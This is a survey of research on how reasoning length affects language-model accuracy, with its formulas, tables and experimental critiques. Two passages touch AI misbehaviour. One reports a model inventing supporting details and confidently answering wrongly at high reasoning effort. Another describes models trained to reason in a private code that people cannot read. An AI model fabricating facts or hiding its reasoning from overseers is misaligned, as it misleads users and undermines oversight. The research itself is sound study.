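Gema and colleagues built new tasks partly because longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on existing ones. They tested Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on three standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, and on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant information to GSM8K problems. Accuracy did not fall with larger reasoning budgets on any of the four. But the models used fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on each set, so this does not contradict Ghosal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on GSM8K fell when they forced small models to write about 16,000.

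Distractors seem to lower accuracy most when they look like part of a calculation. In three more versions of the counting task, the distractors were about language models, cognitive biases or philosophy. One was the claim that about 90% of models would agree with a user who said there were four items. Accuracy stayed almost perfect, dropping by about two points at most.

The fall in Opus 4's accuracy disproves the claim that more reasoning never hurts a capable model, and comparing versions of a task helps to find the cause. Tasks like these don't measure how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that would produce this failure, and people rarely ask how many fruits they have after describing two of them.

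Real prompts do contain irrelevant material, such as old messages and loosely related search results. To imitate such prompts more closely, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 counting questions with natural-sounding distractors. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were still less accurate with larger reasoning budgets, so the effect doesn't depend on clumsy wording. But the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 for distractors that would lead the reader to overthink, so these questions are no more typical of what people ask than the original ones.

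Models may do better on some simple puzzles without a long chain of thought, even when the puzzles have no added distractors. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the easiest versions, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputes the last result. A tower of 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves, and models that failed to list every move did very well when the prompt asked for a program that prints them. The comment also points out that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, since each move in this puzzle is easy to work out.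 These criticisms don't affect the result on easy puzzles, but that result compares reasoning with little or no reasoning, so it can't show that accuracy falls as a reasoning trace gets longer.

### Distractors in other models and tasks

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing datasets, including AIME 2025 and GPQA. As distractors, they used random documents, unrelated chat histories, and misleading text that another model wrote to resemble the question. They tested seven reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, which were not in Gema and colleagues' study.

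The misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. This drop is the effect of adding distractors, not of reasoning for longer. Its size varied between tasks. Gemini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on AIME, but from 84% to 33% on a set of questions that require combining several documents.

The researchers also compared answers of different natural lengths. With distractors, accuracy fell on all the benchmarks as reasoning got longer, but without distractors it rose on some. These results extend the pattern to more models and more realistic tasks, but they have the same weakness as any comparison of natural lengths.

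Training can reduce the harm from misleading text in a prompt. Lee, Jo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning with an extra reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt. Its average score on prompts with misleading text rose from 24.6 to 33.4, compared with 31.5 when they rewarded only correct answers.

*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that training reversed the effect of reasoning length in a model that answers questions about sound. The original model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning made its results erratic, with no clear benefit from length. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length, and the best version peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens. These traces are much shorter than those of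 most reasoning models, but the result is further evidence that the effect of longer reasoning depends on how a model learned to reason.

### Recalling facts

Longer reasoning should help least when the answer is a fact that the model either remembers or doesn't. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-5, on three sets of factual questions without access to search. Depending on the model, they varied reasoning length by changing the effort setting, changing the token budget or adding "Wait" repeatedly.

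Accuracy mostly stayed flat as reasoning grew longer. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, but did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, as the smallest budgets had often stopped them before they finished.

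However, wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b and 9 for GPT-5 between low and high reasoning effort. This share can rise without accuracy falling because models could also say that they did not know. The prompt for most models told them to answer only if they were sure. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

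Whether this counts as harm depends on how we score wrong answers. Longer reasoning made little difference if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, but it made several of these models less useful if a wrong answer is worse, as it would be for medical advice. Some models showed the opposite effect. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at higher reasoning effort, but on SimpleQA 93% of that improvement came from declining to answer.

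In one high-effort trace, gpt-oss-20b guesses that a researcher received an award "maybe in 2005", then invents supporting details, becomes "fairly sure" and gives the wrong answer. At low effort, it says it doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers appear on average 17% of the way through high-effort traces and 46% of the way through low-effort ones. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so their wrong answers probably came after about three times as many tokens. The model seems to have searched for longer before guessing, and then had thousands of tokens left in which to support the guess.

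Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy hardly improves. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, can't be worked out from anything else, so a model that hasn't stored any information about them can't find them by reasoning longer. Reasoning may still help a model find a stored fact that it can't immediately recall, or combine several facts, which would fit the early gains on FRAMES.

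## Experiments that separate length from content

Most ways of lengthening a model's reasoning also change its content. A few experiments separate the two, either by varying the number of tokens while keeping the reasoning steps nearly the same, or by corrupting the steps without changing the length much.

### Short and long traces with the same plan

A model's longer answers to a question are often the attempts that went badly. Wang and Reid reduced this problem by comparing only traces that solve a question in the same way. They sampled many answers to each question and looked for pairs that followed the same plan, where the longer trace had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with all numbers masked. The effect of length is then

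$$\Delta = \text{accuracy of longer traces} - \text{accuracy of shorter traces} = \frac{W - L}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $W$ is the number in which only the longer trace is right, and $L$ is the number in which only the shorter one is right.

The experiment covered 25 models on MATH500. In the raw samples from one of them, Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252, so longer traces were more often wrong. The link nearly vanished when the traces being compared had the same plan. For reasoning models other than DeepSeek's own distilled ones, the longer trace was on average half a percentage point less accurate ($\Delta$ = −0.005). This difference is on a different scale from the correlation, but it is very small, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

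Longer traces did help in two groups of models. DeepSeek's distilled models gained an average of 1.9 points on MATH500, and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that other teams had trained from the same base model, with the same teacher and recipe, gained nothing, so Wang and Reid attribute the effect to a peculiarity of DeepSeek's released weights. Models without training in long reasoning also gained on GSM8K, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 for a very small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off. On MATH500, these models gained an average of only 0.4 points.

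The results depend on what a language model counts as the same plan, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rejudge 6,065 of the pairs, including every pair in which only one trace was right. The estimate for DeepSeek's models rose to 3.2 points, and the estimate for other reasoning models stayed close to zero. But the estimate for ordinary models on MATH500 changed from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.4, which makes that result much less reliable.

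Matching the plans probably leaves out one of the main ways longer reasoning can do harm. If a model finds a correct solution, doubts it and switches to another method, its trace probably no longer matches a short one that stopped at the first solution. The comparison therefore shows that using more tokens on the same approach makes little difference to the accuracy of most reasoning models, but it doesn't rule out overthinking.

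### What the surplus text contains

Wang and Reid then examined the extra text in the longer trace of each pair. A language model that was not told which traces were correct labelled this text using ten categories, such as restating, elaborating, checking, and testing a value by substituting it back into the problem.

In every group of models, restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost. Checking was more common when the longer trace won, both for DeepSeek's distilled models and for the other reasoning models. A second labeller found the same, and two analyses that compared only word frequencies were consistent with these results.

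The content account predicts this, since a check can catch an error and a restatement usually can't. It also counts against the pure added-computation account, which predicts that 200 tokens of restating should help as much as 200 tokens of checking. But the evidence is correlational, and a model may be more likely to run a neat check when its solution is already going well.

### One trace in few words and in many

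In their other main experiment, Wang and Reid had a language model rewrite a model's trace in a terse version and a wordy one, both of which had to contain the same calculations in the same order of dependence. The model being tested then read the question and one of the rewrites and completed the sentence "The answer is". They tested four models on eight sets of problems, seven of which Jin and colleagues had also used when they lengthened the examples in prompts.

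If a rewrite contains the result, a model can copy it without reasoning. The researchers therefore replaced the numbers in every rewrite with a placeholder, which they call redaction. In their example, someone has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The redacted version still describes these events, but the model has to calculate 14, 9 and 18 itself.

The wordy version did better in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset under one of the two methods for checking that the rewrites were equivalent. Gains were typically one to four points, but a few effects were much larger. On the last-letter puzzles, wordy rewrites raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy by 27.6 points. On the coin puzzles, they raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 16.4 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 20.6. The paper's main count is 25 of 32, but this includes combinations in which only one of the two methods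 showed a gain, which makes a positive result easier to get.

Redaction complicates the comparison because it removes more of the content from terse traces than from wordy ones. A terse trace consists mostly of numbers, so redaction leaves little more than placeholders joined by plus and minus signs, while a redacted wordy trace still shows who gave what to whom. The researchers checked that the two versions had the same content before redaction, but the model was given the redacted versions, which no longer matched. Some of the gain from wordiness therefore probably comes from information that only the wordy version kept.

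Wang and Reid also ran a stricter form of redaction on a smaller sample, which made the typical gain from wordiness 3.24 times as large. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the gain rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the structure of the prose, not from the numbers or the token count. They also warn that the size of these gains means little, because heavily redacted text is very unusual input.

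### Disagreement between judges

The two methods for checking equivalence gave quite different results. One is a program that compares the rewrites' calculations and features such as length, and the other is a language model that reads the rewrites. Gains were three to four times as large with the program, and five combinations had a gain with the program but no gain or a loss with the language model.

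Each method was biased towards one kind of rewrite. On GSM8K, the program accepted 28.8% of one writer's terse rewrites but only 12.9% of its wordy ones. The language model accepted wordy rewrites more readily. The wordy rewrites that passed the program's check may have been unusually good, which would explain the larger gains. When Wang and Reid used only rewrites that both methods had accepted, the gains fell by about half.

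They acknowledge several other limits. Their language-model judge agreed with a stronger one on 88.3% of cases, which they consider too low to treat a single judge's verdicts as ground truth. Three of the four models that read the rewrites were Qwen models, as were the judge and one of the writers. Rewrites by that writer, Qwen3-32B, helped more than the models' own, but its wordy versions were also 17% to 45% longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of better prose from that of greater length. The results count against a purely length-based explanation, but they can't rule out some contribution from added computation.

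### Padding a terse trace with irrelevant text

A simpler experiment in the same paper tests length more directly. Wang and Reid started from correct solutions to GSM8K problems and made versions with average lengths from 19 to 285 words, without redacting the numbers. They cut off the last step so that the model couldn't copy the answer. They also padded the 19-word version to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text, and compared it with a 139-word version that was entirely about the problem.

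| Model | Gain from padding the terse version | Advantage of relevant words over padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 points | +24.7 points |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Only Mistral-7B showed a clear gain from padding, about a sixth of its gain from relevant words. Padding slightly lowered the accuracy of the two largest models. Most of the benefit came from the 19-word version, which already raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly.

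The advantage of relevant words is hard to explain if only content matters, since all the versions were meant to express the same steps. It was largest for Mistral-7B, which solved only 48% of the problems with the terse version, so a weak model may need the steps spelled out. The researchers also didn't check these versions for equivalence, and some of the longer ones may have added a useful fact. On StrategyQA, the general-knowledge questions, however, the wordiest version lowered accuracy by about four points for two of the four models tested.

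*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) reports a similar result for an image generator that writes a plan before drawing. The generator scored 0.88 with no plan, 0.83 with filler as long as its usual plan, and 1.27 with the plan itself, which averaged 131 words. It scored 1.24 with a single informative sentence from another model.

### Training on traces from other problems

The opposite approach keeps the reasoning tokens but makes their content useless. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every step of the record.

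The researchers trained one set of models on correct search records and another on swapped records, in which each maze was paired with the search record from a different maze. In both sets, the final path was correct for the given maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved.

| Training data | Same type of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with open spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
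| Mazes without loops, path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops, correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, correct records | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, swapped records | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record, yet they scored about as well as the other models or much better. Reinforcement learning then raised the swapped model's score on mazes without loops from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its records were still always invalid.

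This result is the best evidence so far for the idea that content doesn't matter. A swapped record has nothing to do with the maze, so it resembles very long, varied filler, and the model could learn to work on the real maze at those positions. But the records may also have helped during training. Each one shows hundreds of search steps through a grid, which could teach a model how grids work even if the grid is the wrong one. The model trained only on paths had far less text to learn from. Making the model trained on swapped records answer without writing a record would help distinguish these explanations.

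The result also seems to depend on starting from an untrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a vast amount of text. They call the results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because fine-tuning on swapped records greatly improved the model. However, fine-tuning on the paths alone worked better on four of the five types of maze. On mazes with long corridors, the model scored 78.2% with paths alone, 76.6% with swapped records and 99.3% with correct ones.

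### The same experiment with arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, using computer-generated school mathematics problems. They trained small models on problems that needed up to 15 operations and tested them on problems that needed up to 23. They swapped the working between problems and also shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of the correct working.

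| Working in the training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

In this experiment, swapped working led to lower accuracy than no working. The 81.7% comes mainly from short problems, which a model can solve without working. On the hardest problems, the swapped model did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%.

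The two tasks may differ because irrelevant tokens add only parallel computation, while a chain of 15 dependent calculations benefits from serial computation. A maze may be better suited to parallel computation. Its answer is also a long list of moves, so the model still generates many tokens that depend on one another.

The results with scrambled working support the state account. When 30% of the sentences were scrambled, no trace passed the researchers' checks, but the model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as with no working. The scrambled sentences still contained the right values, and the sentences after them were intact. Scrambling every sentence removed the benefit, perhaps because the model then often had to write a result before the results it depended on.

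### Why spoiling a trace at test time is different

A model trained on swapped traces learns to take the answer from the problem, because the traces are useless for predicting it. Ordinary reasoning traces usually contain correct results, so a model trained on them learns to rely on them. If researchers corrupt that model's trace only at test time, the model has had no chance to learn to ignore the trace.

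When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with an incorrect one in the solutions they gave to models, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, models did 9 to 34 points worse with an altered solution than with no reasoning. The altered solutions still gave the models extra token positions to compute at, but the models used the false content.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested a closer equivalent of swapping by inserting irrelevant, incorrect or misdirecting thoughts into the reasoning of models that had learned to reason normally. In the worst case, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Large models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked to judge them, but recovered poorly when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning.

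The maze experiment shows that a model can learn to do without meaningful traces, though the test-time experiments show that ordinary models haven't. Milder flaws in training data may do little harm. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written traces that ended in wrong answers could improve mathematical reasoning more than training on correct solutions written by people. Many steps in those traces may still be correct, and their style is closer to the model's own than the style of the human solutions is.

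### Reasoning in tokens without a human meaning

If tokens help because they store results, a model should be able to reason in a code that nobody else can read. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to do this with a vocabulary of 64 new, initially meaningless tokens. A model could write a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens before its response.

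In the first stage of training, each example contained a question, a written chain of thought, a row of the new tokens and the answer. The researchers blocked the answer's positions from attending to the written reasoning, so information from that reasoning could reach the answer only through the new tokens. The second stage trained the model to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both stages, reinforcement learning rewarded token sequences that led to good responses. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, with token counts that include the response.

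| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, ordinary working | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Written reasoning, with further training | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| New tokens, with further training | 90.8% | 144 |

The new tokens gave nearly the same accuracy as written reasoning with less than a tenth of the text. The model with pause tokens had about as many positions to compute at, but scored 12 points lower. That model had less training, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

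Varying the size of the new vocabulary is a better way to separate length from content. If the vocabulary has only one token, sequences can differ only in length. With 64 tokens, each token can carry up to six bits of information, since $64 = 2^6$. Performance rose on all three benchmarks tested as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, but larger vocabularies did not improve it further. The limit on length was the same throughout, so the number of positions doesn't explain the improvement.

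Ramji and colleagues also shuffled the new tokens after the model had written them. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, although the number of tokens was unchanged. Some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar order, but the model evidently relies on more than the tokens being present. Cutting the sequence to 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 6.0 points.

These results fit the state account very well. They fit the content account only if content includes a private code, and the model learned that code partly from human-readable reasoning. On harder problems, it is less clear that the method works independently of ordinary text. On AIME 2025, the model averaged 3,438 tokens, at most 128 of which could be new, so it may have done much of its reasoning in the response itself.

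### Discouraging particular words

Another way to test whether all tokens are equally useful is to make some of them rarer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly with quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. Severe quantization made models less accurate and their reasoning much longer. Cutting the weights of the smallest distilled DeepSeek model to three bits lowered its accuracy on MATH500 from 85.6% to 47.0% and lengthened its traces from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 52% of its errors, the three-bit model had reached the right answer but did not give it as its final answer.

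The researchers chose 50 tokens that express hesitation or a change of direction, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Before each token is picked, a model gives every candidate a score, $z$. The software lowered the scores of the 50 chosen tokens by a fixed amount:

$$z' = z - \lambda$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the odds of a chosen token against any other fall to about 37% of their original value. The model could still write "wait", but was less likely to.

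Penalising the hesitation words shortened traces by an average of 12% to 23%, depending on $\lambda$, across six quantized versions of the smallest model and five benchmarks. Average accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Lotfi and colleagues then applied the same penalty to other sets of 50 tokens. Penalising random tokens had almost no effect. Penalising mathematical symbols, digits and formatting made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Making the hesitation words more likely lengthened traces by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

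Added computation alone can't explain this pattern. Shorter traces were as accurate as longer ones when the missing text was mostly hesitation, and longer traces were less accurate when a penalty on digits made it hard for the model to write its calculations. The harm from that penalty is not surprising, but it shows how much accuracy depends on which tokens a model can write.

The penalty also shortened traces by 5.6% to 10.0% in models that had not been quantized, and raised their average accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Those accuracy gains are probably overestimates, since the researchers reported the best of eight values of $\lambda$ for each model. They tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming.

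These results are in some tension with Wang and Reid's finding that checking is associated with correct answers, because models often begin a check with "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that the word tends to introduce a new idea or a correction before the right answer has become likely, and usually introduces a further check of an existing result after that. A fixed penalty discourages both uses, though a model can still check its work without the word. The penalty may therefore help a quantized model, which hesitates too often, more than a model whose hesitation is usually justified.

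## Mathematical models of why accuracy peaks and then falls

Several of the experiments found a length at which accuracy peaks. Lee, Rush and Vafa studied what moves the peak but did not explain why accuracy falls after it. Other researchers have proposed formulas that might explain this. The formulas differ on how an extra token leads to a wrong answer, and so on whether the tokens have to mean anything for that to happen.

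### Easier steps, but more of them

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, start from long sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7. A language model can do one addition per step, which takes six steps, or three per step, which takes two. Small steps are easier to get right, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. If a single mistake spoils the answer, the accuracy with $N$ steps is

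$$A(N) = \alpha\,[(1-\sigma)(1-E)]^N$$

Here $\sigma$ is the chance of writing down the wrong sub-problem, and $E$ is the chance of answering a sub-problem incorrectly. The constant $\alpha$ does not depend on $N$, so it doesn't affect where accuracy peaks. In the simplest version, $E = T/(NM)$, where $T$ is the number of additions in the whole problem and $M$ is the model's ability, roughly the most additions it can do in one step.

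The peak is easier to find with logarithms. Writing $a$ for $T/M$, and assuming that both kinds of error are fairly rare in any one step,

$$\ln A(N) \approx \text{constant} - \sigma N - \frac{a^2}{2N}$$

The term $\sigma N$ is the cost of having more steps, and $a^2/2N$ is the cost of making each step too hard. Their total is smallest, and accuracy is highest, at

$$N^* \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{2\sigma}} = \frac{T}{M\sqrt{2\sigma}}$$

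Suppose a problem has 24 additions, $M$ is 30 and $\sigma$ is 1%. The peak is at 5.7 steps by the approximation and 6.2 by the exact solution. The table shows accuracy at different numbers of steps, leaving out $\alpha$. The last column uses the same numbers but squares $T/(NM)$, so that errors fall faster as steps get smaller.

| Steps | Additions per step | Simplest version | Errors fall faster |
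|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 19.8% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 12 | 35.3% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 6 | 39.3% | 81.6% |
| 6 | 4 | 39.9% | 84.5% |
| 8 | 3 | 39.7% | 85.1% |
| 12 | 2 | 38.7% | 84.0% |
| 24 | 1 | 34.8% | 76.5% |

Accuracy stays low in the simplest version because smaller steps don't reduce the expected number of wrong sums. Halving the size of each step halves its chance of error but doubles the number of steps. With these numbers, accuracy cannot exceed $e^{-0.8}$, or about 45%.

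Wu and colleagues prove that very long chains also fail under much more general assumptions, which cover the last column. Their measurements suggest that, as steps get smaller, errors fall faster than in the simplest version. When they trained small networks on such sums, the loss (a measure of prediction error) on sub-problem answers was about 10,000 times higher for steps of twelve additions than for steps of one. The simplest version would give a factor of about 12.

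The formula also shows why the peak moves. A more able model has a higher $M$ and can do more in each step, so doubling $M$ halves the best number of steps. A longer problem needs more steps, but Wu and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ also rises in proportion to $T$, because picking the right sub-problem out of a longer expression is harder. The best number of steps then grows roughly with the square root of $T$. A problem with four times as many additions is best solved in about twice as many steps, each with about twice as many additions.

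To test this, they trained networks with five to nine layers to solve sums. A marker before each solution set the number of additions per step. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of steps, and the peak moved as the formula predicts. In one experiment on sums with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Because the researchers chose the number of steps and every solution was complete, the experiment avoids the problems of both forced reasoning and natural length. The results are good evidence that dividing a problem too finely can lower accuracy, at least in a small network trained only on sums.

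Their evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. They sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 hard questions from MATH, using simple and complex worked examples to vary the length. Accuracy was highest at 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. But the examples controlled length only loosely, so many of the long solutions may have been long because they were going badly.

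The formula's main weakness is that it doesn't account for models correcting their mistakes. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as more ways to divide up a task, and don't model them separately. If each step had a 1% chance of an unfixable mistake, a trace of 1,000 steps would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Reasoning models solve many problems with traces of well over 10,000 tokens, so they must either correct most of their mistakes or make very few that matter. The formula probably describes a short chain of arithmetic better than a long trace with many checks.

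In this explanation, accuracy rises only if the tokens carry intermediate results. A row of dots would not help, because it does not divide a sum into smaller ones. A private code for those results would work as well as ordinary digits, which fits the state account. The later fall in accuracy requires only that each added step has some chance of going wrong.

### Answers that scatter

Ghosal and colleagues leave out the steps and look only at how much a model's final answers vary. They imagine that answers lie along a line and that the model's answers form a bell curve around their average. The reward is a second bell curve, centred on the best answer. The expected reward is then

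$$R(s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\; e^{-d^2/2s}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's average answer and the best one, and $s$ is the sum of the variances of the two curves. To find the peak, we set the derivative of $\ln R$ to zero:

$$-\frac{1}{2s} + \frac{d^2}{2s^2} = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad s = d^2$$

Suppose the best answer is 20 but the model's answers average 17, so $d$ = 3. The expected reward is about 0.030 at $s$ = 2, 0.081 at $s$ = 9 and 0.038 at $s$ = 100. If the answers hardly vary, they rarely get near 20. Some variation brings more of them close to it, but too much spreads them over numbers far from it. If the average is already right, any extra variation lowers the reward.

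Ghosal and colleagues argue that longer thinking mainly increases $s$. On this view, the early gain in accuracy is an illusion, because the model's average answer has not improved. They found that answers grew more varied under budget forcing, which fits the formula. But variety would also grow if forcing led the model to correct some answers at first and replace good ones later.

A bell-shaped reward is an odd choice for mathematics, where 19 is as wrong as 500 if the answer is 20, but this doesn't matter much. Even if the reward curve is so narrow that only 20 counts, widening the spread of answers makes 20 more likely at first and less likely later. The assumption that answers lie along a line is harder to defend, because the options in a multiple-choice question have no natural order and an algebraic slip can produce an answer far from the right one.

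Accuracy can still peak without a line. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 98% of the time and the right answer 2% of the time. If its answers become more varied, the wrong answer might fall to 41% and the right one rise to 15%, with the rest spread over eight other answers. With still more variation, all ten answers would approach 10% each, so accuracy would rise and then fall even though the model never got better at the problem.

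But random scatter like this can make the right answer more common only if it isn't already the most common one. Scatter is therefore a poor explanation for the early rise under forcing on GSM8K, where even the smallest model was already right more than four times out of five. Scatter could have spoiled many more answers than it fixed, so some of that rise was probably real correction.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, adapt the idea to right-or-wrong answers. They used reinforcement learning to train many versions of three small models, penalising long responses to different degrees. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate average length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while an unpenalised version scored 19.5% with over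 12,000. The pattern was milder for a smaller Qwen3 model, whose unpenalised version mostly matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

They then sampled many answers to each problem and found the most common one. As responses got longer, the most common answer was right on more of the problems, even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or fallen. In the longest responses, however, a growing share of the answers differed from the most common one.

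Longer reasoning can lower the accuracy of single answers while raising the accuracy of a majority vote. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and 90% of its answers to those problems agree with it. A single answer is then right 54% of the time. If longer reasoning makes the most common answer right on 70 problems but reduces agreement to 70%, single-answer accuracy falls to 49%, while majority-vote accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

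So scatter may well explain the fall in these experiments, but the rise was real, since longer reasoning also made the most common answer more accurate. The scatter may have a simpler cause, though, which is that some responses were cut off. Responses in training were limited to 16,000 tokens, and if a similar limit applied in the tests, models averaging over 12,000 tokens would have left some responses unfinished. An unfinished response lowers ordinary accuracy without changing the most common answer among the finished ones. Each point on the curve is also a differently trained model, so length was not the only thing that varied.

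The variance explanation assumes only that generating more tokens makes the final answer less predictable. It could apply even if the tokens were meaningless, and it doesn't explain why predictability falls.

### A state that becomes harder to read

Wu and colleagues' formula treats every step in a trace as equally risky. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that later steps are riskier, because the model has to find the current state of the problem in a longer and longer text. They write the chance of an error at step $i$ as

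$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_0 + g\,i$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is a basic error rate and $g$ is the amount by which it rises with each step. The chance of getting through $n$ steps without an error is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\varepsilon_0 n - \frac{g\,n(n+1)}{2}\right)$$

They tested 12 models on puzzles that require turning one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbouring items. For GPT-4o, they estimate that $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.02 and $g$ is 0.001, so the error rate is 3% at the tenth step and 5% at the thirtieth. The table compares this with a constant error rate of 2%.

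| Swaps needed | Constant error | Rising error | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% | 78% |
| 22 | 64% | 50% | About 50% |
| 30 | 55% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 37% | 10% | Below 10% on longer puzzles |

The formula fits well, but Guo and colleagues chose its two numbers to match these results. They call the point where accuracy reaches 50% the "deterministic horizon". For the 12 models, it lay between 19 and 31 swaps.

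This formula has no peak, since accuracy falls from the first step. The lower rows also contain different, longer puzzles, so the results can't show that a model would do better on a given puzzle by reasoning less. Adding a rising error rate to Wu and colleagues' formula would move the peak to fewer steps and make the fall steeper.

Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that a step of the same difficulty is more likely to fail late in a trace than early. Guo and colleagues found that a constant error rate fits the data significantly worse than a rising one. However, they compared short puzzles with long ones, not early steps with late ones in the same trace. The simplest version of Wu and colleagues' model would produce a similar curve, because it assumes that $\sigma$ rises with the length of the problem. If the language model does one operation per step, the errors also compound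 to give a term in $T^2$.

Guo and colleagues also tried to separate the two explanations by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length. The model's accuracy on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps rose by only 0.9 points. They argue that a gain of at least five points would have favoured the rival explanation, but acknowledge that they chose this threshold themselves. A long puzzle still has many steps after such training, so Wu and colleagues' formula doesn't clearly predict a large gain. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised the accuracy of each of the 12 models by about a point or less.

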